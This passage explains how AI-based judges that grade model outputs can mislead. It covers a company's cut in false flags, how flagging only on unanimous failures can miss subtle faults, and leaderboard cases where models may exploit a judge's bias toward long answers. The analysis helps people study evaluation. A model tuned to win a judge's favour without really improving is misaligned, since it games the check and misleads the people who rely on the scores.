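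*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) reports that at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, only 0.6% of the judges' flags were correct. The company then chose a suitable model for each of its 21 judges, relaxed the grading rules and flagged an output only if the judge failed it on every repeated run. The share of correct flags rose to 49%, and false flags fell by 99%. On a synthetic set of very serious failures, all 21 judges still caught every case.

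Less serious failures are easier to miss. If each run independently catches a subtle failure 70% of the time, all three runs will catch it only 34% of the time. Russell's figures don't rule out such losses. If 6 of 1,000 original flags were correct, a new system that kept all 6 would raise about 12 flags in total, and one that lost one of them would raise about 10. The rounded percentages would be the same in both cases. To find the missed failures, someone would have to review outputs that the judges had passed.

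### Causes that are hard to separate

When a new model rises on a leaderboard, its answers may be better, or its developers may have learned which kinds of answers the judge scores highly. They may also have trained it on text from the judge or a related model. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, raise a similar problem for search engines, where language models now rank documents, help people write them and judge the results.

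The leaderboard's history alone rarely shows whether developers exploited the judge's bias or gave users what they liked. AlpacaEval's length correction lowered the rankings of many open models, which Dubois and colleagues found consistent with the idea that those models had exploited the judge's bias toward long answers. But the rankings would look the same if the developers had favoured long answers because users liked them.

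Li and colleagues could attribute the changes in Arena-Hard's ranking to the judge because the answers stayed the same. A leaderboard that changes its judge can isolate the effect in the same way, by having the new judge grade the old answers. Having the old judge grade new answers is less informative, since a higher score could mean that the answers are better or that they are more closely adapted to that judge.

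Chatbot Arena's votes can help tell these apart, but they partly share the same weakness. Dubois and colleagues call them a "silver standard" because visitors may weigh surface features more than accuracy. Developers can also tune their models to win votes, and a judge with the same preferences as the voters will then score those models higher too.
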